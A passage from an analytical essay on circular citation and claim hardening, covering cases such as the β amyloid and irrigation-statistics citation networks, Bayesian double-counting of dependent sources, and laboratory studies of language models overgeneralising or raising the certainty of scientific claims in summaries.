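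One applicant wrote that the early appearance of the precursor protein justified "our focused investigation of Aβ", and cited two papers. In the first paper, the timing was only a hypothesis. The second called it likely and cited the first as its source. The proposal seemed to have two sources for the timing, but it had one hypothesis and a paper that repeated it. This is a circular citation in the sense used here, and it helped to justify a funded grant.

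The β amyloid case also closely resembles the tessarin case, but its citation network contained real experiments on the main claim, some for it and some against, which a careful reader could have gone back and compared. If a claim starts as a model's conjecture, there may be no experiment anywhere in its network.

### Two numbers about irrigation

A larger study comes closer to that situation. Many papers about water and farming begin by saying that irrigated agriculture produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. For *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025), Puy, Linga and colleagues gathered 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024 that stated one of these figures or were cited for it. They recorded the citations and followed each chain to its end.

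About 30% of the documents were end points, which cited nothing further for the figure. Only about 1.5% of the end points contained supporting data, but their number made it look as if many people had worked out the figure independently. Some end points gave the figure without a source, and others didn't contain it at all. For instance, at least six authors or teams cited a 2014 United Nations report on water and energy for the 40% figure, but the report doesn't contain it.

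Puy and colleagues report that about 80% of citation paths for the crop figure and 60% for the water figure ended without data. In each case, roughly half of these paths were dead ends and the other half stopped at a document that gave the number without support. Another 11% ended at documents the researchers couldn't obtain, some of which may contain data.

A long list of references didn't necessarily lead to evidence. One document gave 23 citations for the 70% figure, but eight of those citations were to works that didn't contain it. In total, 39 citation paths from that document reached no original data.

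The earliest original source in the network for the 40% figure is a book by the Soviet hydrologist L'vovich, which appeared in English in 1979. He forecast that 40% of the world's grain in 2000 would need to come from irrigated land. Only one document in the network cites the book, and Puy and colleagues think it probably had little influence. They couldn't establish where the modern figure came from.

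The most cited source for both numbers is Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Citations that lead there do reach data, but the data can be rather poor. Aquastat's figures on irrigated grain cover only 47 countries from 1995 onwards, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and almost all these values are carried over from earlier years.

### Claims can soften too

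Puy and colleagues also checked whether each document stated its figure flatly, such as "70%", or qualified it as an approximation, a range, or an upper or lower limit. In 9% of citation paths, a qualified statement became a flat one. In about 8%, authors added a qualification that their source didn't have.

Hardening and softening were almost equally common here, which looks more like careless paraphrasing in both directions than a consistent habit of making claims sound more certain. Greenberg's article gives examples of hypotheses that became facts but doesn't count facts that became hypotheses, so it can't show whether claims usually gain or lose certainty.

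However, the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. Dropping "approximately" from a percentage is a much smaller change than dropping "may" from a claim about the cause of a disease. The irrigation result is a good reason not to assume that every retelling strengthens a claim, but it doesn't show how often hypotheses come to be stated as facts. The 70% figure also still lacks a source when "about" is added to it.

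Other changes altered what the numbers meant. One study turned 40% of calories into 40% of food production. Some authors confused water withdrawal with water consumption. A district could withdraw a lot of water for irrigation and still leave plenty for its neighbours, because the crops don't consume all of it and some flows back into rivers and the ground.

### The letter about addiction

Citation can distort real data even when authors cite the original source directly. In 1980 the New England Journal of Medicine printed a five-sentence letter in which Jane Porter and Hershel Jick reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had been given narcotics.

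Leung and colleagues found 608 citations of the letter, according to Becker's 2017 editorial in the BMJ. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing author had represented the letter. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, 72% of the citations used it as evidence that opioid treatment rarely led to addiction, and 81% didn't mention that the patients were in hospital.

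Porter and Jick's letter reported an observation, not a hypothesis, so this isn't transmutation. But later authors applied that observation to people Porter and Jick hadn't studied. Getting a few doses in hospital is very different from taking tablets at home for years. Most of these citations would have passed a check limited to whether the letter existed and mentioned a low rate of addiction.

Citations of the letter rose sharply in the mid-1990s, when the opioid painkiller OxyContin came on the market. This suggests that authors had a new use for the letter, and that it didn't spread only because writers copied one another.

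It is harder to say how the citations affected patients. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets That It Fed The Opioid Crisis*, a story about people misreporting a source, drops a hedge from its own source. It says Leung and colleagues found that misrepresentations of the letter led to a dramatic increase in prescribing. But they measured citations, not prescriptions, and the story later quotes their more cautious wording: "We believe that this citation pattern contributed" to the crisis.

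### How often citations are wrong

*Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* (Ngatuvai, Autrey and colleagues, 2021) puts the rate of inaccurate citations in biomedicine at about 20–26%. The range comes from earlier work on how accurately papers cite their sources, including a 2015 meta-analysis by Jergas and Baethge.

Each citation in a chain can introduce an error. If one citation in five is wrong, and errors at each step are independent, the probability that three in a row are all correct is 0.8³, or about 51%. At an error rate of 26%, it is about 41%. These figures are only illustrative, because many errors are too small to affect a paper's argument, and authors who copy from each other don't make independent mistakes.

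An author can copy a claim and its reference from another paper's introduction without opening the cited work, and the new paper will look as if it rests on the original source. Ngatuvai and colleagues mention a survey in which only 4% of published scientists said they regularly checked the citations in articles they read. They also warn that authors favour papers that already have many citations, which brings those papers still more.

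Even people who complain about bad citations can make citation errors. David Hutchon, an obstetrician, responded to Fergusson's *Inappropriate referencing in research* (2009), the BMJ editorial that accompanied Greenberg's study. He objected that a British guideline on caesarean section cited a review for the possible harms of delayed umbilical cord clamping, although the review's author had said there was no evidence for two of those harms. Hutchon had raised this with the BMJ in 2007, and he now admitted that some references in his own letter had been misnumbered and didn't support his statements.

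### What the path counts measure

Greenberg's most dramatic figures are counts of citation paths. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold while supportive paths rose 777-fold. By those figures, there were about 90 supportive citations and 284 supportive paths in 1996.

Most of that difference follows from the way paths combine. If ten papers are arranged in five rows of two, and each paper cites both papers in the row below, there are 16 citations and 104 paths. Adding five more rows in the same pattern brings the totals to 36 citations and 4,052 paths. Citations have grown 2.25-fold and paths 39-fold, although no author has behaved differently.

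Although 63% of the citation paths passed through one review, this doesn't mean that 63% of authors relied on it. Paths multiply, so if 100 lead into a review and 50 lead out, 5,000 longer paths pass through it. The figure does show that the review was central to the network, but reviews are probably central in networks about well-supported claims too. Greenberg compared this review with randomly chosen papers, not with a leading review of a sound claim.

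The same problem affects the 7,848 supportive paths that he traces to the three citations misusing the study of five patients. The three misleading citations are worth knowing about, but the number of paths mostly reflects how many later papers cited the papers containing them.

Puy and colleagues describe their irrigation percentages as shares of paths, but the formula in their methods section divides the number of documents that lead to a given kind of end point by the total number of documents. A document may cite one report that lacks the figure, another that gives it without a source, and a good dataset. It would then count towards both kinds of bad ending, even though one of its paths reaches data. Puy and colleagues add the two shares together to get 60–80%, so they may count some documents twice. The finding that about 1.5% of end points contain data doesn't have this problem.

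Deciding what a citation means also takes judgement. Greenberg grants that readers may disagree about whether the study of five patients confirms the claim, since two of the patients had a few affected fibres. Someone who counted the study as weak support would find five critical papers instead of six, and no diversion in this case. Amato's checks make simple copying errors less likely, but they don't remove the need for judgement.

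The simpler counts are more persuasive because they don't depend on how many chains run through the network. Readers can check which of the ten data papers were cited and whether a cited document contains the claim.

### Weak sourcing and false claims

A badly sourced claim can be true. Puy and colleagues ran simulations that combined the available datasets and models to see what values they would support. For water, 95% of the results lay between 70% and 85%, so the usual figure of 70% is at the low end but not absurd, even though most people who use it can't say where it came from. The usual figure of 40% for crops has less support. The simulations for wheat and maize gave values from 18% to 50%, and about 80% of the results were below 40%.

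These studies also don't show how many scientific claims have such a history, because researchers don't usually spend months tracing a statement they consider well supported. The same analysis of a random sample of claims, including some that later experiments confirmed, would help. Established facts might also show a great deal of amplification, because authors have little reason to go back to the original experiment.

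A further problem with Greenberg's study is that he was a party to the dispute. In *Inclusion Body Myositis* (2009), a review from the same year, he argued against the β amyloid theory, accused its supporters of citation bias, and recommended research on the breakdown of cell nuclei in muscle, which he had published on. The competing-interests statement in the BMJ study doesn't mention this. His position doesn't change the citation counts, but it may have influenced which claim he chose and which data he treated as critical. An analysis by someone with no preferred theory, or by a supporter and an opponent working together, would be a useful check.

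The β amyloid theory persisted after his study. *Sporadic inclusion-body myositis* (2011) still gave degeneration inside the muscle fibres the main role, but described its relation to inflammation as unsettled. Greenberg himself, in *Theories of the Pathogenesis of Inclusion Body Myositis* (2010), called understanding of how the disease works "extremely poor".

Later reviewers have tended to think that inflammation comes before degeneration. Benveniste and colleagues favour a sequence in which immune cells enter the muscle, the fibres' protein-disposal systems become overloaded, and amyloid then accumulates and worsens the damage. They mention a study that found no β amyloid in patients' muscle, but add that the technique may not have been sensitive enough. *Emerging therapies in idiopathic inflammatory myopathies* also describes several lines of evidence for this order, although the debate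 continues.

If that is right, the subclaim that came to be treated as fact in Greenberg's network had the order wrong. The broader claim could still be partly true, because a protein that appears late can do harm. Citation analysis couldn't have shown which is the case, because that takes experiments on patients' muscle.

Treatment results haven't settled the question either. Greenberg later founded Abcuro, a company that developed an antibody against certain immune cells. In 2026 the antibody failed its main test in a trial of 272 patients (Fierce Biotech, *Abcuro's KLRG1 antibody flunks phase 2/3 muscle disease study*). The Myositis Association (2026) noted signs of improvement in patients with milder disease, but a trend in a subgroup is weak evidence when the main result has failed. The failure doesn't support the β amyloid theory, since a drug can fail because it is given too late or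 targets the wrong immune cells.

A table in *Integrative Approaches to Myopathies and Muscular Dystrophies* (2025) still lists β amyloid inclusions as a feature of the disease and β amyloid accumulation among its degenerative processes, with no hedge. Some researchers report such deposits, so the entry isn't simply an error. But a student or a model relying on the table would find no sign that anyone had disputed these claims.

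## What counting one source several times does to a probability

A reader who finds four papers linking tessarin to Holm's neuropathy has to decide how much they should change the probability that the link is real. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then

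new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the reader starts with a probability of 0.10 and each paper, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the papers report four independent experiments, the ratios multiply to 3⁴ = 81. The odds rise from 1/9 to 81/9, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.90.

Suppose only one paper reports an experiment and the other three repeat its result. They would have repeated it whether or not tessarin causes the disease, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 for a reader who already knows the original. The odds rise only to 3/9, a probability of 0.25. If all four papers go back to a chatbot's guess and there was no experiment, every ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.10.

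That last figure assumes the guess carries no information. A chatbot that has learned from a large literature might name true causes more often than false ones. But this chatbot named tessarin because tessarin resembles another harmful protein, and a reader whose probability of 0.10 already accounts for that resemblance shouldn't count it again.

Copies can also carry a little information if the people making them are good judges. If experts are 1.2 times as likely to repeat a true result as a false one, the three copies together have a likelihood ratio of 1.2³, or about 1.7, and the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.37, which is still far below 0.90.

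Readers usually don't know whether papers are independent, but even a slight suspicion should make a large difference. Say an experiment supports the link 60% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it isn't, which gives the same ratio of 3. Four independent experiments would all support a false link only 0.16% of the time, whereas one experiment and three copies would do so 20% of the time. Unanimous support is therefore partly a sign of copying. For a reader who began with a 10% suspicion that the papers were copies, the combined ratio is

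(0.9 × 0.6⁴ + 0.1 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.2⁴ + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 8.2

This is a tenth of the 81 that a trusting reader would use, and it gives a probability of 0.48. With a suspicion of 50%, the probability is 0.29.

### Partly dependent sources

Papers can also share errors without copying each other, for example if two laboratories use the same faulty test for tessarin. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

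There is a standard formula for the simplest case, in which *n* equally accurate sources estimate the same quantity and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single source. Independent sources would give the same variance if their number were

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four sources with a correlation of 0.8 therefore provide as much evidence as 4/3.4, or about 1.2, independent sources. If their errors follow a normal distribution, the combined likelihood ratio in the tessarin example is 3 to the power of 1.18, or about 3.6, which gives a probability of 0.29.

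More sources of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows, which is 1.25 here. A thousand such papers would provide only slightly more evidence than four. Clemen and Winkler likewise found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

The formula assumes that every pair of papers has the same correlation, but a real literature might contain two independent experiments, one with fifty copies and the other with none. It also assumes that each source provides some evidence. If four papers repeat a guess, their effective number is 1 because they agree perfectly, but even that one source has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it shouldn't change the probability at all.

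### Readers who learn from other readers

The 0.90 in the first example comes from counting one result four times. In a chain of papers the error can be much larger, because each author may have made it already. Eyster and Rabin (2010) studied people who make decisions one after another and treat everyone before them as having relied only on private information. The third person in the line counts the first person's evidence twice, once directly and once through the second person. The fourth counts it four times, and the number keeps doubling. (The general formula in their introduction, 2ᵏ⁻¹ for person *k*, is one doubling ahead of this example.)

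Suppose the first of four papers reports an experiment with a likelihood ratio of 3, and each later author adds no data but states a confidence based on all the papers so far. A fifth author who treats every stated confidence as new evidence counts the experiment eight times. The combined ratio is then 3⁸, or 6,561, which raises the probability of the tessarin link from 0.10 to 0.999.

In Eyster and Rabin's main example, each person also receives fresh evidence and can express exactly how confident they are. Fully rational people in this situation always reach the truth eventually. Naive people became completely confident in the wrong answer in 11% of simulations, because misleading early evidence outweighed everything that came later.

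Informational cascades are a different problem, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people deciding in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private clue, which is right with probability *p*, and sees what earlier people chose but not their clues.

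Say Ana goes first. She follows her clue, so her choice reveals it. Ben makes the same choice if his clue agrees with hers and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If Ana and Ben both adopt, Cleo should adopt too, even if her own clue is unfavourable, because together their choices outweigh it. Everyone after Cleo is in the same position, so later choices reveal nothing about later clues. The probability that the group eventually settles on the wrong choice is

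(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

When each person's clue is right 70% of the time, the chance that a cascade settles on the wrong answer is about 25%. Someone deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching a long line of other people helps very little. If a hundred people pooled their clues and took the majority view, they would almost never be wrong. Cascades also start quickly. Even when the clues are nearly worthless, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is less than 0.1%.

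People in a cascade can work out that it rests on very little evidence. If a hundred diners in a row choose the same restaurant, Eyster and Rabin's rational observer infers only about two favourable clues, while the naive observer infers a hundred. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore expect a little new public evidence to be able to reverse a cascade. A naive herd is harder to reverse because its members are certain.

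Circular citation looks more like the naive herd. Greenberg wrote that distorted citation can generate "information cascades", but a rational cascade justifies only low confidence, and some authors called the β amyloid claim an established fact. The cascade model still helps explain missing evidence. A researcher who has read that several studies implicate tessarin, and then finds none in a few samples, may reasonably conclude that the samples were poor and never mention them.

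### Which results get published

A false claim can become accepted as fact even if nobody copies anything, because evidence against it may go unpublished. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that tests one claim repeatedly. Every test is real, but positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones, and readers don't correct for this. The community stops testing when its belief in the claim rises high enough to accept it as fact or falls low enough to reject it.

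In one version of the model, a test wrongly supports a false claim 5% of the time and misses a true one 20% of the time. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16, and a negative one multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. If researchers publish every positive result and a fraction *r* of negative ones, the share of published tests that support a false claim is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95r)

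When every result is published, 5% of the published tests of a false claim are positive. When only one in ten negative results is published, the share rises to 34%. A positive result moves belief further than a negative one, so the two balance when about 36% of published tests are positive. By this arithmetic, if less than about 9% of negative results are published, each new paper on a false claim makes readers more confident in it on average.

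Such a low rate is plausible. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of registered antidepressant trials, in which 37 of 38 positive studies were published as positive. Only three of 24 negative studies were published as negative, and another five were published as if they were positive.

Demanding more evidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If belief in a false claim tends to rise with each paper, a higher threshold only gives it more time to rise. In versions where the false-positive rate was 25% and fewer than about three in ten negative results were published, stricter standards made the community more likely to accept a false claim. The problem also got worse when the real false-positive rate was higher than the one researchers reported, as happens when they try many analyses and publish the one that worked.

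A negative result may become easier to publish once people believe a claim, because it is then surprising. When Nissen and colleagues added this effect to their model, the community accepted far fewer false claims. So reviews that list tessarin as a cause of Holm's neuropathy might discourage laboratories from testing it, but they would also make a negative result easier to publish.

The model also leaves out that researchers often lose interest in a claim before settling it, and that a false claim may eventually conflict with other things they know. Nor does it include copying. Starting from even odds, three positive results in a row are enough to raise the probability past a threshold of 99.9%. One false positive and two papers repeating it would have the same effect on readers who mistook the repetitions for new tests.

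Copying would also raise the share of negative results that journals need to publish. If each positive result gets one copy that readers mistake for a new test, and negative results get none, the break-even rate for publishing negative results rises from about 9% to 19%.

### When an answer comes back as evidence

So far, the readers and authors have been people. If a model both answers questions and reads texts that its answers have influenced, the same claim can go round repeatedly. A simple equation illustrates this, though nobody has fitted it to a real system. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so that evidence adds instead of multiplying. An experiment with a likelihood ratio of 3 adds ln 3, or about 1.1. Let x(t) be the support for a claim in the system's answer in round *t*, measured in log-odds above its starting probability. Then

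x(t+1) = e + g·x(t)

Here *e* is the real evidence, which the system reads again each round, and *g* is the share of its last answer's support that comes back looking like new evidence. *g* can be greater than 1 because one answer may end up in several papers.

Suppose there is no real evidence about tessarin, so *e* is zero, but in round 0 the system mistakes a conjecture for an experiment and raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.25. What happens next depends on *g* and on what the system does with its old belief:

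| What the system does each round | g | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts again from 0.10 and rereads the record | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Starts again from 0.10 and rereads the record | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Starts again from 0.10 and rereads the record | 1.2 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Keeps its last answer as its prior | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

If *g* is below 1, the unsupported conjecture fades. At 1 it persists, and above 1 it grows without any new data.

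The bottom row follows a different equation, x(t+1) = x(t) + g·x(t). This system adds the returning evidence to a belief that already contains it, so any positive *g* makes the belief grow. If *g* is 1, the support doubles each round, as it does in Eyster and Rabin's line of people. A system that keeps a running probability and updates it on whatever was published since the last update would have this problem unless it could recognise its own earlier answers.

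If there is some real evidence and *g* is below 1, a system that rereads the record settles at

x = e / (1 − g)

With one real experiment and *g* at 0.75, the system counts four times the true support and reaches a probability of 0.90. This is the same mistake as counting one experiment and three copies of it as four experiments, even though the system started from the right prior each time. A single weak experiment against tessarin would likewise make the system much too confident that the protein is harmless.

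Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, found a similar threshold in a more detailed model. One language model learns from the beliefs of many users and tells them its combined estimate. Each user treats the estimate as independent, although it partly reflects what that user believed before, and the model then learns from the user's updated belief. The group becomes permanently stuck on a false value if

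(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the model gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the model's. This product does roughly the job of *g* for a round trip from the model to its users and back. When it was 0.9, simulated groups approached the truth. At 1.1, all 15 simulations ended on a false value.

The users in these simulations can go wrong even though they keep making accurate measurements of their own. Their measurements add the same amount of information each round, but the double-counted confidence multiplies. Errors from the first few rounds therefore gain too much weight for later measurements to correct.

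With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, which Qiu and colleagues consider a fairly weak condition. However, they assumed these weights and didn't measure them. They also point out that people may give less weight to a larger group, so adding users doesn't necessarily push the product above 1.

They did look for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, though in other cases it rose. The loop would produce a drop, but so could people using a new version for different tasks. Less variety also doesn't show that anyone came to believe something false.

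Feedback doesn't always make confidence grow without limit. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), people average the opinions around them instead of adding them up as evidence, and an AI system trained on those opinions supplies one more to average. Nobody's estimate can go beyond the range of the original ones, but an unsupported claim can still get more weight than it deserves, because the system passes on opinions it has already influenced.

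Acemoglu and colleagues compare the group's final estimate with the average of everyone's original information. The system's developers can choose training weights that improve the final estimate across a wide range of social networks if the system updates slowly enough, but practically no weights do so if it updates too quickly. They also found that several local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, did better than one global system. In their model, using local systems keeps a mistake about one topic from spreading to others.

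### Chauhan's index

The three multipliers in Chauhan's index describe a single pass through a pipeline. They don't cover what comes back afterwards, so they are not an estimate of *g*. Chauhan applies them to a "null result gap", the share of hypotheses that a literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan puts these shares at 92% and 36%, a gap of 0.56.

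Chauhan uses the same symbol first for 2.18, the product of the three multipliers, and then for 1.22, that product times the gap. Chauhan says the second figure isn't a probability and interprets it as a sign of saturation, where almost nothing pushes the system to mention failures.

But if 36% of the hypotheses are true, the gap can't exceed 0.64, which is what it would be if the literature presented every hypothesis as successful. Chauhan also tries lower multipliers, with products of 1.52 and 1.33, but these give gaps of about 0.85 and 0.75, still above the maximum. If the 2.18 instead multiplied the odds that a hypothesis is presented as successful, the share presented as successful would rise from 92% to about 96%, and the gap only from 0.56 to 0.60.

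The retrieval multiplier also seems to count some of the bias twice. Chauhan bases it partly on a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. That publication bias is already part of the gap before any retrieval system searches the literature.

The index also cannot show that a pipeline reduces bias, because Chauhan defines every multiplier as at least 1. A system that searched specifically for failed replications might call for a retrieval multiplier of 0.8, which the definition doesn't allow. Chauhan argues that the true amplification may be larger than the product of the multipliers, since a biased search makes a biased summary more likely. It could also be smaller, because if the search has already left out the negative papers, the summary has fewer of them to omit.

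Chauhan's four failure modes are sounder than the index, and describing them in terms of probability makes them easier to tell apart. In ghost evidence accumulation, a reader multiplies likelihood ratios from sources that share an origin. In replication laundering, a claim comes back as confirmation of itself, which is the feedback equation with *g* above zero.

The other two don't require circular citation. In "confident rediscovery", a system proposes an idea that later experiments have already undermined, because it found only the early positive papers. It has therefore left out evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use, which a large replication study in 2016 failed to support. "Confidence miscalibration" means the system's stated confidence is much higher than the replication record justifies, and any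 of the other three could cause it.

### How large is g?

We can't tell from theory which row of the table describes a real system, and nobody appears to have measured *g* for one. That would require separate measurements of how often answers get into papers, how often other authors repeat them, how often the system finds the resulting texts or learns from them in training, and how much weight it gives them. If an answer leads to five texts, and each returns a fifth of the answer's original support, *g* is 1. If authors restore the hedge or the system recognises the texts as copies, *g* could be close to zero.

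*g* probably also differs a great deal between claims. Six texts might be everything ever written about tessarin and Holm's neuropathy, so one more paper prompted by a chatbot would noticeably change the record. The same paper about smoking and lung cancer would barely matter among thousands of studies. Obscure subjects are therefore the most likely to have a high *g*, and they also have the fewest experts who might notice.

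A rough estimate of *g* wouldn't be enough to predict what happens to a claim. At a *g* of 0.8, the system exaggerates real evidence fivefold, and at 0.9 tenfold. At 1.1, the probability it assigns to a claim can rise to certainty even if there was never any evidence for it.

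## Laboratory tests of how models restate and weigh claims

The size of *g* depends partly on how a model handles the texts it reads. It may state a claim more strongly than its source did or give a weak source too much weight. Researchers can test for both under controlled conditions because they know exactly what text they gave the model. Each experiment covers only one or two links of the loop, and most use findings from real papers rather than a model's own conjectures.

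### Summaries that widen a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether models broaden scientific conclusions when summarizing them. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals, and compared each summary's conclusions with those of the original text. They counted a summary as broader if it turned a finding about particular patients into a statement about a whole group, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into advice.

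One of the papers reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added a claim about safety that wasn't in the original conclusion.

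According to the paper's abstract, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. These figures come from summaries of 100 medical abstracts, and they subtract the 20 abstracts that already contained a broad conclusion. With a simple prompt, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries contained one, which gives the 26%. With another prompt, 93 of LLaMA's did, which gives the 73%. The net figure understates how often LLaMA overgeneralised, because the 20 abstracts that were already broad couldn't count as newly broadened. LLaMA broadened 73 of the 80 narrow abstracts, or 91%.

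Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the systems with human specialists, who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch. They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain broad conclusions. That figure is an odds ratio (4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70), which is larger than the ratio of the two rates. If half the human summaries contained a broad conclusion, the models' rate would be 83%, or 1.7 times the human rate. If a fifth did, it would be 55%, or 2.7 times the human rate.

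The specialists also set a high standard for comparison, because they were writing for other specialists and their summaries weren't significantly broader than the articles. A university press office might have written broader ones.

Chauhan relies on this study for the generation multiplier, but a broad conclusion can also be negative. One abstract reported that coffee did not significantly increase a type of irregular heartbeat during the study, and a summary stated generally that coffee doesn't increase it. This overgeneralises a null result, so it would strengthen the evidence against a claim.

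Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. On the medical abstracts, the net increase was 14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30 for GPT-4 Turbo and 45 for ChatGPT-4o, but 21 for ChatGPT-4.5. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used the older models through a programming interface and most of the newer ones through public websites, where they couldn't control the settings.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Anthropic's Claude for summaries because none of the three versions they tested differed significantly from the abstracts in the number of broad conclusions. This is convincing for Claude 2, which produced 19 to the abstracts' 20. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40, almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41. The difference from the abstracts fell just short of statistical significance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and just reached it for ChatGPT-4.5, which is a poor reason to prefer one to the other.

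Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with its count falling from 31 to 24. Nobody knows why. All ten models are now at least a year and a half old, so the same prompt may work differently today.

This test also can't detect the change that matters most in the tessarin example, the loss of the word "may". "Tessarin may contribute to Holm's neuropathy" is already a present-tense statement about a whole disease, so a summary that dropped "may" would make the claim more certain without making it broader.

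### What happens to the "may"

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether models change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it. Five models paraphrased 397 one-sentence scientific findings or rewrote them as a newspaper might report them. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without knowing which was which.

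In one case, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the report and gave the disease as the explanation. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating a disease the patient didn't have.

Even when simply paraphrasing scientific findings, the models changed the level of certainty in 37.5–64% of outputs. For news rewrites, the range was 44–75%. They changed the certainty of the radiology sentences less often.

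Most of the models raised certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But GPT-5.4 nano and LLaMA 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific findings, and LLaMA lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain scientific sentences, the ones most like the student's sentence about tessarin.

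The 129 people who checked a sample of the pairs often disagreed about certainty, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini matched the group's average verdict better than a typical participant did, so the overall rates are more trustworthy than the model's judgement of any one sentence.

Belem and colleagues also tried larger models on the news rewrites and the radiology paraphrases. They conclude that size doesn't reliably reduce distortion, but the direction of the changes in the news rewrites is more encouraging:

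| Model | News rewrites with higher certainty | News rewrites with lower certainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

When paraphrasing news stories, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of findings about as often as the smallest model in its family did, but it was twice as likely to make a finding sound weaker as to make it sound stronger. The pattern reversed in radiology, where GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 16.2% of paraphrases and lowered it in 2.8%.

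Belem and colleagues tested whether models harden claims they have already learned to be true by asking each model how far it agreed with the findings. The models' answers had no meaningful correlation with how they changed the findings. The models may instead be following the conventions of science journalism, since Claude Haiku and Gemini often wrote that scientists had "discovered" something. But people who wrote real news stories about the same findings changed the certainty in only 23.9% of cases. This comparison is rough because their task was slightly different.

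Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common, which removes the average bias. But if an author generates several versions of a sentence and keeps the one that sounds best, the sentences that reach the literature could still be too certain.

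Setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero may reduce one fault but make another worse. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion fell by 76% when they did this. When Belem and colleagues did the same, distortions of certainty became more common, and most of the additional distortions increased certainty.

### Retelling a claim many times

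A claim may be summarized several times as it spreads through the literature. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own paraphrases, the scientific findings changed mainly in the first round, but the radiology sentences kept getting more certain. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. If each round had an independent 20% chance of permanently raising a sentence's certainty, the figure after five rounds would have been 67%, so the later rounds had less effect than the first.

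Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains. They wrote a 195-word news story about a plan to renovate three libraries and gave it to Gemini 3.0 Flash, with instructions to pass the important parts on to another AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received each message and did the same, for 100 steps. They repeated the chain 100 times.

On average, fewer than nine of the story's 26 marked details survived, and most of the others were lost within 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words. The name of the town always survived, while quotations, percentages and hedges usually disappeared within a few steps. Asking the last copy to write for a human reader didn't restore any details, since it had only the shortened message to work from.

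Ghafouri and Ferrara take the rapid loss of hedges as a sign that tentative claims turn into firm ones, but the evidence for this is weak. The story contained only two marked hedges, and its marked claims disappeared just as quickly. If the whole prediction that the budget will "likely" rise is dropped, the hedge is lost without the prediction being restated as fact.

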